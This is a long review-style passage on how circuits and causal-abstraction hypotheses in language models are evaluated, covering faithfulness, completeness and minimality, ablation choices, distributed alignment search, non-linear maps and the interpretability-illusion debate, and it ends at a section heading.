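*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-studied circuit in a language model. The task is to finish a sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands somebody a drink. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, nearly always assigns a higher logit to "Mary", the indirect object, than to "John". The difference averages 3.56.

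Wang and colleagues explained this with 26 attention heads. Some of them detect that a name has occurred twice. Others use that information to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group, the *name movers*, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of the other heads with their averages over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved information the task depends on, because all of those sentences repeat a name.

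The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the network's, or 87% of it. This is a plain ratio, without the correction for the empty circuit. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running, so the 87% includes some contribution from the MLPs as well as the heads. When they knocked out every MLP after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

Wang and colleagues also found a reason not to rely on faithfulness alone. When they knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads that had not been copying the name to the output began doing so. This is the two-pathway problem in a real language model. They suspect the cause is dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

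They therefore added two more criteria. A circuit is *complete* if it contains everything the network uses for the task. To test this, one removes the same set of components $K$ from both the circuit and the network, and checks that they still behave alike. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$\left| m(C \setminus K) - m(N \setminus K) \right|$$

should be small. If the network has a spare that the circuit lacks, removing the main component will damage the circuit far more than the network.

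A circuit is *minimal* if it has no unnecessary parts. A spare looks unnecessary as long as the main component works, so it isn't enough to remove one component and see whether anything changes. The criterion is that for every component $v$ there is some set $K$ whose removal makes $v$ matter, so that

$$\left| m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - m(C \setminus K) \right|$$

is large.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists faithfulness, completeness and minimality as the criteria for evaluating circuits. Completeness is the hardest to establish, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The circuit looked complete when Wang and colleagues tested random subsets and whole groups of heads. They then searched for bad cases by adding one component at a time to $K$, and found sets for which the circuit and the network differed by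 up to 3.09, nearly as much as the whole effect they were trying to explain. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and they could not interpret most of them. The minimality results were better, as every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of $K$.

For comparison, they scored a simpler circuit that left out the spare name movers and the heads that push against the correct answer. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the network's. Judged by faithfulness alone, this circuit would have been the better one, despite its known omissions. Removing heads at random or by group showed that it was less complete, but the targeted search found equally bad cases for both circuits.

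One of their checks did not use ablation. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When an added sentence mentioned Mary again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John. This supports the general idea of the algorithm but not the list of heads, and Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

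### Changing the ablation

The figure of 87% depends on choices that most readers of the paper would pass over. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, count six choices in designing an ablation:

- how finely to divide the network, for instance into heads or single neurons;
- whether to ablate whole components or only particular connections between them;
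- what to put in place of the original activations;
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some;
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a run on a contrast input;
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues then rescored the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores. Replacing activations with those from contrast inputs gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and ablating at every token position also lowered the score. The test closest to the original hypothesis ablated connections at specific positions and gave a median well above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the correct name more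 strongly than the network does, so it isn't a better result than 87%.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the network's. For example, if the network's logit differences on two prompts were 4 and 1 and the circuit's were 3 and 2, averaging first would give a score of 100%, because both average 2.5. Dividing first would give 75% on one prompt and 200% on the other, for an average of 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found substantially higher percentages when they divided first.

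In this example, the average also hides failures on individual prompts. On real prompts, the middle half of the indirect-object circuit's scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. If the circuit were a true account of the mechanism, its average score should not depend on errors in opposite directions cancelling out.

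Another of their cases shows that activations from a contrast input can push a model toward a wrong answer. The task is to name which of three sports an athlete plays, and the contrast input always names an athlete from a different sport. When they replaced the whole model's activations with averages, it was right about a third of the time, which is chance. When they used activations from the contrast input instead, it was never right, because the replacements carried the wrong answer. The published circuit also got 0% under that test. This does not refute its discoverers, who only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, but it does mean that the circuit had to overcome misleading information as well as supply the right answer.

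Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes everything outside the circuit, including the information that a name should come next, so a faithful circuit has to include the components that supply it. Average activations preserve that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name. On this view, two scores can differ because they measure different tasks, and researchers should specify which task they mean. This argument is convincing for the choice between zeros and averages, but it doesn't explain why the score also changed with the order of the arithmetic and the number of prompts used to compute an average, since neither changes the task.

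### Comparison with random circuits

A score of 0.87 is hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits would score. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the criteria for judging circuits into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from tiny transformers compiled from written programs, and four were found in trained models.

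Three of the tests are strict. The *equivalence* test checks whether the circuit and the network are equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. The *independence* test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's performance is statistically independent of the intact network's, as it should be if the circuit alone is responsible for that performance. The *minimality* test checks whether each connection in the circuit matters more than an irrelevant one would. Since nobody knows which connections are irrelevant, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from those paths.

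Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. None of the four circuits from trained models passed the equivalence test. A circuit for continuing a repeated sequence passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits failed all three. At least for equivalence and independence, a failure is more informative than a pass, because a circuit passes when the test detects no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real one.

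The circuits did much better in comparisons with random circuits. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model. But a random circuit of that size lacks a tenth of the model's connections, and losing a few important ones may be enough to make it unfaithful. The comparison shows that the published circuits contain connections the task needs, but it gives much less reason to think that every connection in them is needed. Shi and colleagues deleted about half the connections in the Greater-Than circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, without making either less faithful.

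They also found that, for the same two circuits, knocking out the circuit hurt performance more than knocking out the entire model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that removing more of a mechanism does more damage. It happened when they replaced activations with those from contrast inputs, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit by.

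### Misranked circuits

An imprecise score would still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly, since a search algorithm only has to pick the better of two candidates. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores do so on 14 tasks. Four use pretrained models with published circuits: the indirect-object, Greater-Than, Python documentation and acronym-completion tasks. The other ten come from InterpBench, a set of small transformers trained to contain known circuits.

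They always compared two circuits of the same size, because a larger circuit would tend to preserve more behaviour simply by keeping more of the network. Each circuit got two numbers. The first is an ordinary faithfulness score on 100 prompts,

$$F_a(S) = -\mathbb{E}_x\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_N(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{S,a}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right],$$

where $S$ is the circuit, $a$ is the type of ablation, and $p_N$ and $p_{S,a}$ are the probabilities that the network and the ablated network give to each possible output. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is 0 if they are identical, so the best possible score is 0 and worse circuits have more negative ones.

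The second number, $Q$, measures behaviour on 100 different prompts. It is the percentage of cases in which the circuit gives the same answer as the intact network, including the network's mistakes. Geng and colleagues always calculated $Q$ with activations from other prompts, whatever ablation they used for $F$. (For Greater-Than, they instead counted how often the circuit named a year later than the starting year, so there $Q$ measures success at the task.) They call a pair *misranked* if the circuit with better behaviour, $B$, gets a worse faithfulness score than the other circuit, $W$:

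$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F_a(W) > F_a(B).$$

In the first experiment, they used no search algorithm. They replaced some of each reference circuit's components, from a single one up to 75% of the circuit, with components from outside it. When $F$ also used activations from other prompts, it misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits in the pretrained models. With zero ablation, the rate on Greater-Than rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is worse than chance. Among the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better $F$ score was on average 25.5 percentage points worse in $Q$.

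Setting activations to zero was not always the worst choice. When Geng and colleagues compared the published indirect-object circuit with edited versions of it, scores based on average activations misranked 33.9% of the pairs, and scores based on zeros misranked 3.9%. Avoiding one kind of ablation therefore doesn't solve the problem.

The second experiment used circuits found by four discovery algorithms. EAP estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, and EAP-IG refines the estimate with integrated gradients. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The fourth is ACDC, which Makou and colleagues also used. Geng and colleagues ran each algorithm up to 30 times per task and compared its circuits with one another. The table gives the share of misranked pairs in the four pretrained-model tasks and, in brackets, the average loss in $Q$ among those pairs in percentage points.

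| Algorithm | Activations from other prompts | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The rates of 13.2% to 24.4% in the first column are the fairest measure of the problem, because $F$ and $Q$ use the same kind of ablation there, but the losses in that column are small. Geng and colleagues tested each of the 100 prompts with activations from three others, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one percentage point is three answers out of 300. They set no minimum difference for a pair to count, and they computed $F$ and $Q$ on different prompts, so chance would have reversed some near-ties. $F$ and $Q$ can also disagree without either being wrong, because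 a tiny change in probabilities can flip an answer when two options are close, and a larger change can leave it the same. The first column is therefore good evidence that $F$ can't separate circuits of similar quality, but weaker evidence that it seriously misleads researchers, although the results for zero ablation are harder to dismiss.

Geng and colleagues blame what they call *context distortion*. The components in a circuit compute normally during the test, but many of their inputs come from replaced activations. A circuit may score well because it handles those unusual inputs rather than because it does what the network does.

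To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the second experiment. In each pair, $Q$ differed by at least 0.5 points and the misranking appeared on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the intact network's activations on some connections outside them. For each pair they tried up to 50 random selections of connections and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. They succeeded in 96 of the 100 cases. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough, which typically meant the outside inputs to a single component. The successes included 49 of the 50 cases in which the replacements had been real activations from other prompts, so using realistic values does not prevent the distortion.

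This is strong evidence that the replaced activations contributed to the wrong rankings. It doesn't show that restoring context generally improves a ranking, because the search kept any selection that worked. It also doesn't provide a better score. Geng and colleagues point out that the restored activations may give a circuit information it could not have computed itself.

In this study, a "better" circuit is one with a higher $Q$. $Q$ is itself the result of an ablation, so it is a second behavioural test and does not check the circuit against the true mechanism. In the network with two sufficient pathways, a circuit with either pathway would match every answer. Geng and colleagues say that a circuit can reproduce the outputs without recovering the mechanism, and their data illustrate this. In nine of the ten InterpBench models, the circuits that EAP-IG found had a higher average $Q$ than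 the circuit the model was trained to contain, and in the tenth both reached 100%. The differences were at most about 2.5 points, but if $Q$ measured whether a circuit is the true mechanism, the known circuit should never have scored lower. The study therefore shows that two reasonable behavioural measures disagree about which circuit is better, but not which of them, if either, tracks the mechanism.

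### Human-found circuits as answer keys

Another way to test a discovery algorithm is to check whether it finds circuits that people have already found. When Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, they treated the published circuits as correct and counted how many of those circuits' connections the algorithm kept and how many other connections it kept. On Greater-Than, ACDC selected 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, and all 68 were in the published circuit. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) also uses manually discovered circuits as its "reference standard".

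The difficulty is that people found those circuits using the same step that ACDC automates. In the workflow that Conmy and colleagues describe, researchers repeatedly replace activations and remove whatever they can without spoiling the output, until they are satisfied with what is left. If ACDC finds the published circuit, it has reproduced the researchers' procedure with much less effort, which is useful. But if the procedure misses a pathway, that pathway will probably be missing from both circuits, and their agreement will look like success.

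Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, draws a stronger conclusion from such agreement. He used reinforcement learning to train a single system to remove connections from GPT-2 small, rewarding it for circuits that are small and faithful. The system trained on variants of three tasks and then found circuits for seven new tasks. Khadka recognised that a high score might only mean that the system had learned to exploit its reward, so he compared its circuits with published ones. For a task about gendered pronouns, the circuit included all seven published components, and for subject–verb agreement it included 11 of 12. He argues that because people had identified these components without using his reward, recovering them shows that the circuits capture the real mechanism.

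Recovering the published components doesn't show that a search has found the mechanism if people accepted those components because they preserved the output under ablation, which is what the reward measures. Two searches that use the same criterion should often find the same components, whether or not those components are the mechanism. The test also counts how many published components a circuit includes without penalizing it for including others. The circuit for gendered pronouns had 628 connections in a graph of 158 components, so it could easily include the seven published ones.

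The circularity is only partial, because the better human studies also include other kinds of evidence. Wang and colleagues, for example, used the weights to check whether the name movers copy names. When they simulated a name mover attending to a name, that name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. An algorithm that picks out those heads has found components with a recognisable function. But this kind of evidence covers only the heads on the list, so it cannot show that the list is complete.

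Agreement with a human-identified circuit doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the published indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%. A circuit can include nearly all the right components but be missing a connection that the rest of the circuit depends on.

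The published circuits are not especially reliable either. Conmy and colleagues warn that their "ground-truth" circuits probably include unnecessary connections and miss important ones. The results of Shi and colleagues support the concern about unnecessary connections. In the tests by Geng and colleagues, the published circuit for Python documentation gave the same answer as the model only 34% of the time, and the circuits from three of the four algorithms did slightly better on average. A circuit that differs from the published one may therefore be more accurate.

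Even a perfect ground-truth circuit would depend on the type of ablation used to define it. Miller and colleagues showed this with a compiled transformer that reports what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but it can be left out if its activation is replaced with one from another input, which preserves the information. Conmy and colleagues had used the zero-ablation circuit as the ground truth but searched with activations from other inputs, and their algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues switched to the ground truth defined by activations from other inputs and had every algorithm ablate connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

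The same problems affect descriptions of what the components do. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used the language model Claude Opus 4.1 to build an agent that runs experiments on a circuit's components and describes the role of each. They scored its descriptions against those in published studies. The agent lost marks for questioning the published label of one head in a small Pythia model. Researchers had called it a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases.

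Agreement was also suspect because Claude could list the heads of the indirect-object circuit and their roles from memory. To test whether the agent was only recalling the answers, Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into its experimental results. Its accuracy fell sharply once noise made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so it was using the evidence to some extent. With less noise, its accuracy barely changed, which could mean either that it remembered the answers or that it could still interpret the results.

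Haklay and colleagues also tried a test that doesn't require a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They measured this change for every pair of heads in a circuit, then scored, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether heads that researchers had grouped together were more interchangeable with each other than with heads in other groups. The published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, while random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groupings therefore reflect something real about the network, although the groups are only weakly separated. The test avoids both human error and memorised answers, but it still relies on how the output changes when someone interferes with the components.

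## Matching a network to a proposed algorithm

Researchers can't tell from a faithfulness score, even a perfect one, what the parts of a circuit compute. *Causal abstraction* is a framework for testing claims about which algorithm a network implements. A researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a small causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. They propose which part of the network holds each variable, make matching changes to the variables and to those parts of the network, and check whether the two outputs agree.

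*MIB* illustrates this with two-digit addition. The proposed algorithm is the one children learn at school. If the two numbers have tens digits $a_{10}$ and $b_{10}$ and ones digits $a_1$ and $b_1$, the carry is

$$c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_1 + b_1 \geq 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The last digit of the answer is the last digit of $a_1 + b_1$, and whatever comes before it is $a_{10} + b_{10} + c$.

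For example, the base input might be 17 + 25, which has a carry of 1 because 7 + 5 = 12, and the answer is 42. The counterfactual input might be 30 + 47, which has a carry of 0. If the algorithm runs on the base input with the carry forced to the counterfactual's value, the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, the last digit is still 2, and the output is 32. To make the same change in the network, the researcher runs it on 30 + 47, records the activations that supposedly hold the carry, and inserts them during a run on 17 + 25. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 32.

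This prediction is hard to satisfy because 32 is the wrong answer to both sums. The network would still output 42 if the activations had nothing to do with the task, and it would output 77 if they held the whole answer.

For an algorithm $A$ with a variable $V$, and a network $N$ with activations $\Pi$ that supposedly hold $V$, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) over many such tests is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,c) \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[ A_{V \leftarrow V(c)}(b) = N_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b) \right],$$

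where $D$ is a set of pairs of base inputs $b$ and counterfactual inputs $c$. The choice of pairs affects how to read the score. Half of the addition pairs in *MIB* are random, and in about half of those the two carries are already equal, so the swap should change nothing. The other pairs, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, keep the tens digits and change the carry. A network that ignored every swap would therefore score about 25%.

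*Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps the values of the hypothesis's variables and resamples everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should perform about as well as before. In an interchange intervention, by contrast, researchers give a variable a new value and expect a new output. To test the carry hypothesis on 17 + 25 with causal scrubbing, a researcher could take the supposed carry activations from 38 + 46, which also has a carry. Activations with no role in the hypothesis could come from any sum.

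Replacing activations that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant can expose a missing pathway. In the earlier network with two sufficient pathways, if the hypothesis includes only node A, node B takes its value from a random input. The output is then wrong whenever the real input is 0 and the random one is 1, a quarter of the time if both values are equally common. But a hypothesis can also pass because it leaves very little to replace. If it treats every detail of every activation as relevant, no replacements are allowed and the test cannot contradict it.

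### Learning where a variable is

To run an interchange intervention, a researcher has to know where the network holds the variable. The simplest guess is a particular set of neurons, but networks often spread one variable over many neurons and use one neuron for several variables. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the location from examples. It looks for new axes, each a mixture of neurons, along which the variable can be swapped by itself. For a base activation $h_b$ and a counterfactual activation $h_c$, the procedure is as follows:

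1. Multiply both activations by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which in effect rotates the axes.
2. Replace the first $k$ numbers of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated counterfactual activation.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
4. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the matching swap, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to bring them closer. The network's own weights stay fixed.

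With $k = 1$ there is only one direction to learn, a vector $v$ of length 1, and the new activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + (v \cdot h_c - v \cdot h_b)\, v.$$

After training, researchers measure IIA on new pairs. But DAS optimises almost exactly what IIA measures, so a high score isn't independent evidence for the map DAS found. Testing on new pairs can show whether a map only fits its training examples, but not whether it gets the right outputs through a mechanism the network never uses.

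### Scores on the benchmark

The causal-variable track of *MIB* compares DAS with four alternatives on five tasks. The crudest alternative swaps the full activation vector. The other three each learn a mask that selects what to swap: individual neurons, principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) or the features of publicly available sparse autoencoders.

Two of the tasks use multiple-choice questions. The proposed algorithm works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the base question labels its options A to D, while the counterfactual question uses other letters and has its right answer second. Swapping in the counterfactual's position should make the model answer B, while swapping in its answer letter should make the model give that letter. Another task, RAVEL, asks for a city's country, continent or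 language. A good map has to make it possible to change one of these without changing the others.

The table gives average IIA across layers, in percent, with the best layer in brackets. All results except those in the last column are for Llama-3.1 8B.

| Method | Position, simple questions | Position, science questions | Country of a city | Carry | Carry (Gemma-2 2B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |
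| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) | 32 (44) |
| Selected SAE features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) | 32 (44) |
| Full vector | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) | 29 (35) |

DAS had the best average for every combination of variable and model except the carry in Gemma-2. This is unsurprising, since only DAS uses the algorithm's predictions to build its features. SAE features had a lower average than plain neurons in all 16 comparisons. This is evidence against the idea that sparse autoencoders generally find the units a network computes with, but the comparisons tested only variables that researchers chose in advance, and a network may use others.

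Some of the highest scores provide little evidence about the algorithm. When the variable was the answer letter, swapping the full vector scored 100% in the best layer for both Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. Near the end of the computation, the activation already contains the answer, so copying all of it copies the answer. The position variable is a better test, and the full vector scored much lower on it.

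The low scores for the carry are also hard to interpret. *MIB* describes the Gemma-2 results as chance and the Llama-3.1 results as faint signs of success. It suggests that the models may have no carry variable, or that they may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate. The second possibility is a reason to try more flexible maps.

### Maps that can fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a fully flexible map makes the test worthless. Causal abstraction requires only that the map be invertible. If it can otherwise take any form, then any algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

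- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The carry example shows how such a map can work. Every sum produces a different activation, so a complicated enough map can identify the sum from its activation. The map can store the carry in one coordinate and the identity of the sum in the others. Swapping in the carry from 30 + 47 then gives a combination that no real sum produces, "17 + 25 with a carry of 0". The map must turn this combination back into an activation, and since no input produces the combination, whoever builds the map can choose any unused activation, including one from which the network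 outputs 32. The network's output then matches the algorithm's, even though the network may never have computed a carry, because the map contains the arithmetic.

A theorem about which maps exist doesn't show that training will find them, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of number lists and should output "true" if the lists match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps like those DAS uses, the IIA of two plausible algorithms dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the network holds their variables in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored close to 100% in every layer, so the scores no longer indicated where the variables were held. Non-linear maps reached more than 80% even on a network with random weights.

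However, a third algorithm, which stores the first list and computes the rest at the end, stayed at about 50%. The non-linear map fitted it to over 99% on 1,000 training examples, but to no more than 55% on 1.28 million. In practice, the size of the map and the amount of data limit which algorithms the map can falsely match to a network.

The results on language models are more worrying. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the first or second person named gives something away. Only the two larger models learn the task. Yet the non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on all four models before training, when the weights were still random. In the largest model, the most complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, although the model only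 began to manage the task at around step 3,000. A linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

These test sentences were new, but their names had also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested with names that were not in the training data, the map no longer worked on the random model. On the trained model, a non-linear map still scored 100% and a linear map scored fairly high. This check takes little extra work, and the result suggests that much of what the map had learned about the random model was specific to the names. Passing it doesn't establish that the model uses the proposed algorithm, because several algorithms could generalise to new names equally well.

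Sutter and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew each network's algorithm. The expressions "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" always have the same truth value but different intermediate steps. The researchers trained one network to use the first expression's steps and another to use the second's. With linear maps, the correct algorithm scored about 100% in the layer trained to hold it, while the wrong one scored around 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored close to 100% in both networks.

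So linear maps can identify the right algorithm when the network stores the variables linearly. The experiment guaranteed this by training the network to keep each variable in its own set of neurons. Nobody has given the same guarantee for an ordinary language model, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store some concepts non-linearly. The dilemma in their title is that a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss a real variable, while one who allows any map may find a variable that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a point in between, and advise deciding case by case.

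### Higher scores from non-linear training

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. One team entered the causal-variable track with two extensions of DAS. The first extension added a small non-linear network to the step that mixes the features, and the second added only a simple non-linear function.

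On RAVEL with Llama-3.1, both extensions raised average IIA from 75% to 83% or 84% for continents, from 58% to 70% for countries and from 63% to 72% for languages. Gains on the simple multiple-choice questions were at most four points. For addition, the team submitted only the simpler extension, which scored 53% on the carry, compared with 54% for DAS.

These gains could come from variables that DAS had missed or from a map that had learned the variables itself. Arad and colleagues raise the second possibility, citing Sutter's result, and call for more controls. But they describe the added network as active only during training. If the final scores came from a map without that network, the map was no more flexible than an ordinary rotation, and the extra layers may just have helped the search find a better rotation. The two extensions also did about equally well, although one can fit far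 more than the other. If the gains came from flexibility alone, the more flexible extension would probably have done better.

Researchers could easily collect the missing evidence by training the same maps on a Llama-3.1 with random weights, or by testing them on cities that never appeared in training. If the advantage over DAS persisted on new cities and was absent from the random model, it would look like a discovery about the trained model. Until then, the higher scores show that DAS had not reached the maximum possible score, but not that the new maps describe the model better.

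### A dormant direction

Requiring the map to be linear doesn't remove the problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping a single direction can produce the predicted output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example has one input $x$, three hidden units and one output:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

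The network outputs $y = x$, and the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first unit also contains $x$ but has no connection to the output. The second unit could affect the output, but it is always 0.

For a base input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Suppose we swap along the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations differ along $v$ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the swap adds $(4/\sqrt{2})\,v = (2, 2, 0)$ to the base activation. The result is (3, 2, 1), which gives an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

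Swapping the third unit would give the same output, but this swap did not change that unit. It took information about the input from the disconnected unit and affected the output through the dormant unit. The same calculation works for every pair of inputs, so $v$ has an IIA of 100%.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object circuit, the heads that influence the name movers are in layers 7 and 8, and they do so mainly by signalling whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them and the name movers but contributes almost nothing to the task. Its hidden layer has 3,072 units and its output has 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer do not affect the output.

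They used DAS to find one direction for name position in the MLP's hidden layer and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Then they removed the disconnected part of each direction and repeated the swaps. In the residual stream, the disconnected part was the part that doesn't affect the name movers' attention. The table shows how much each swap reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names, and how often the model then chose the wrong name, as intended. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

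| Swapped activation | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the residual stream works with or without its disconnected part, but the direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when that part is removed. Swapping the whole MLP, which contains that direction, slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that swapping along the MLP direction activated a dormant pathway. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices.

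In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that could make the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. They argue that this explains why a small change to an MLP's weights can edit a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it.

### The reply

Several developers of DAS disputed this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They don't think such directions are illusions because, in their view, activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, and a good description of a variable may include some of that variation.

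Wu and colleagues first argue that the test also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal, but part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), does not affect the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a swap along the remaining part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the original effect.

This figure holds only if the remaining vector keeps its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap with a vector of length 1. Rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length brings the output back to 5, so the third unit passes the test, but so does the misleading direction. The network has only one output, so removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves the same line. We therefore can't use the three-unit network to tell whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. The GPT-2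 results are better evidence because the two directions behaved very differently there.

The second argument is about the size of the effect. Wu and colleagues treat an IIA of about 4% as finding nothing, and their own experiments gave 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. They object to measuring the logit difference because it can halve without any change in behaviour, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 usually makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the other name, and removing 46.7% of that logit difference would leave it only 6 to 7 times as likely, which is a real change in the model's confidence even if its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues add that circuits often combine several components, and that three with this much influence would reliably change the answer.

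The objection to the factual-recall experiment is more convincing, because each direction there came from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that this tests only the trivial algorithm "return the counterfactual's answer", and that a direction fitted to one pair will probably not work on others. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones. The name-position experiment already met that standard, because its test sentences used different names, objects and places.

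Requiring a high IIA would have ruled out the misleading direction in GPT-2, but not in the three-unit network, where that direction scores 100%. Wu and colleagues accept this and treat the direction as a second correct description of the same computation. Makelov and colleagues partly agree, because rotating the hidden layer of that network would make the "misleading" direction the one that carries the signal, so the labels are somewhat arbitrary. But they reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which are separate components. The dispute therefore matters most when a researcher claims that a particular component holds a variable. Swapping the whole activation of the layer 8 MLP tests that claim without a learned map, and the model never changed its answer when this was done.

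## Random networks as negative controls

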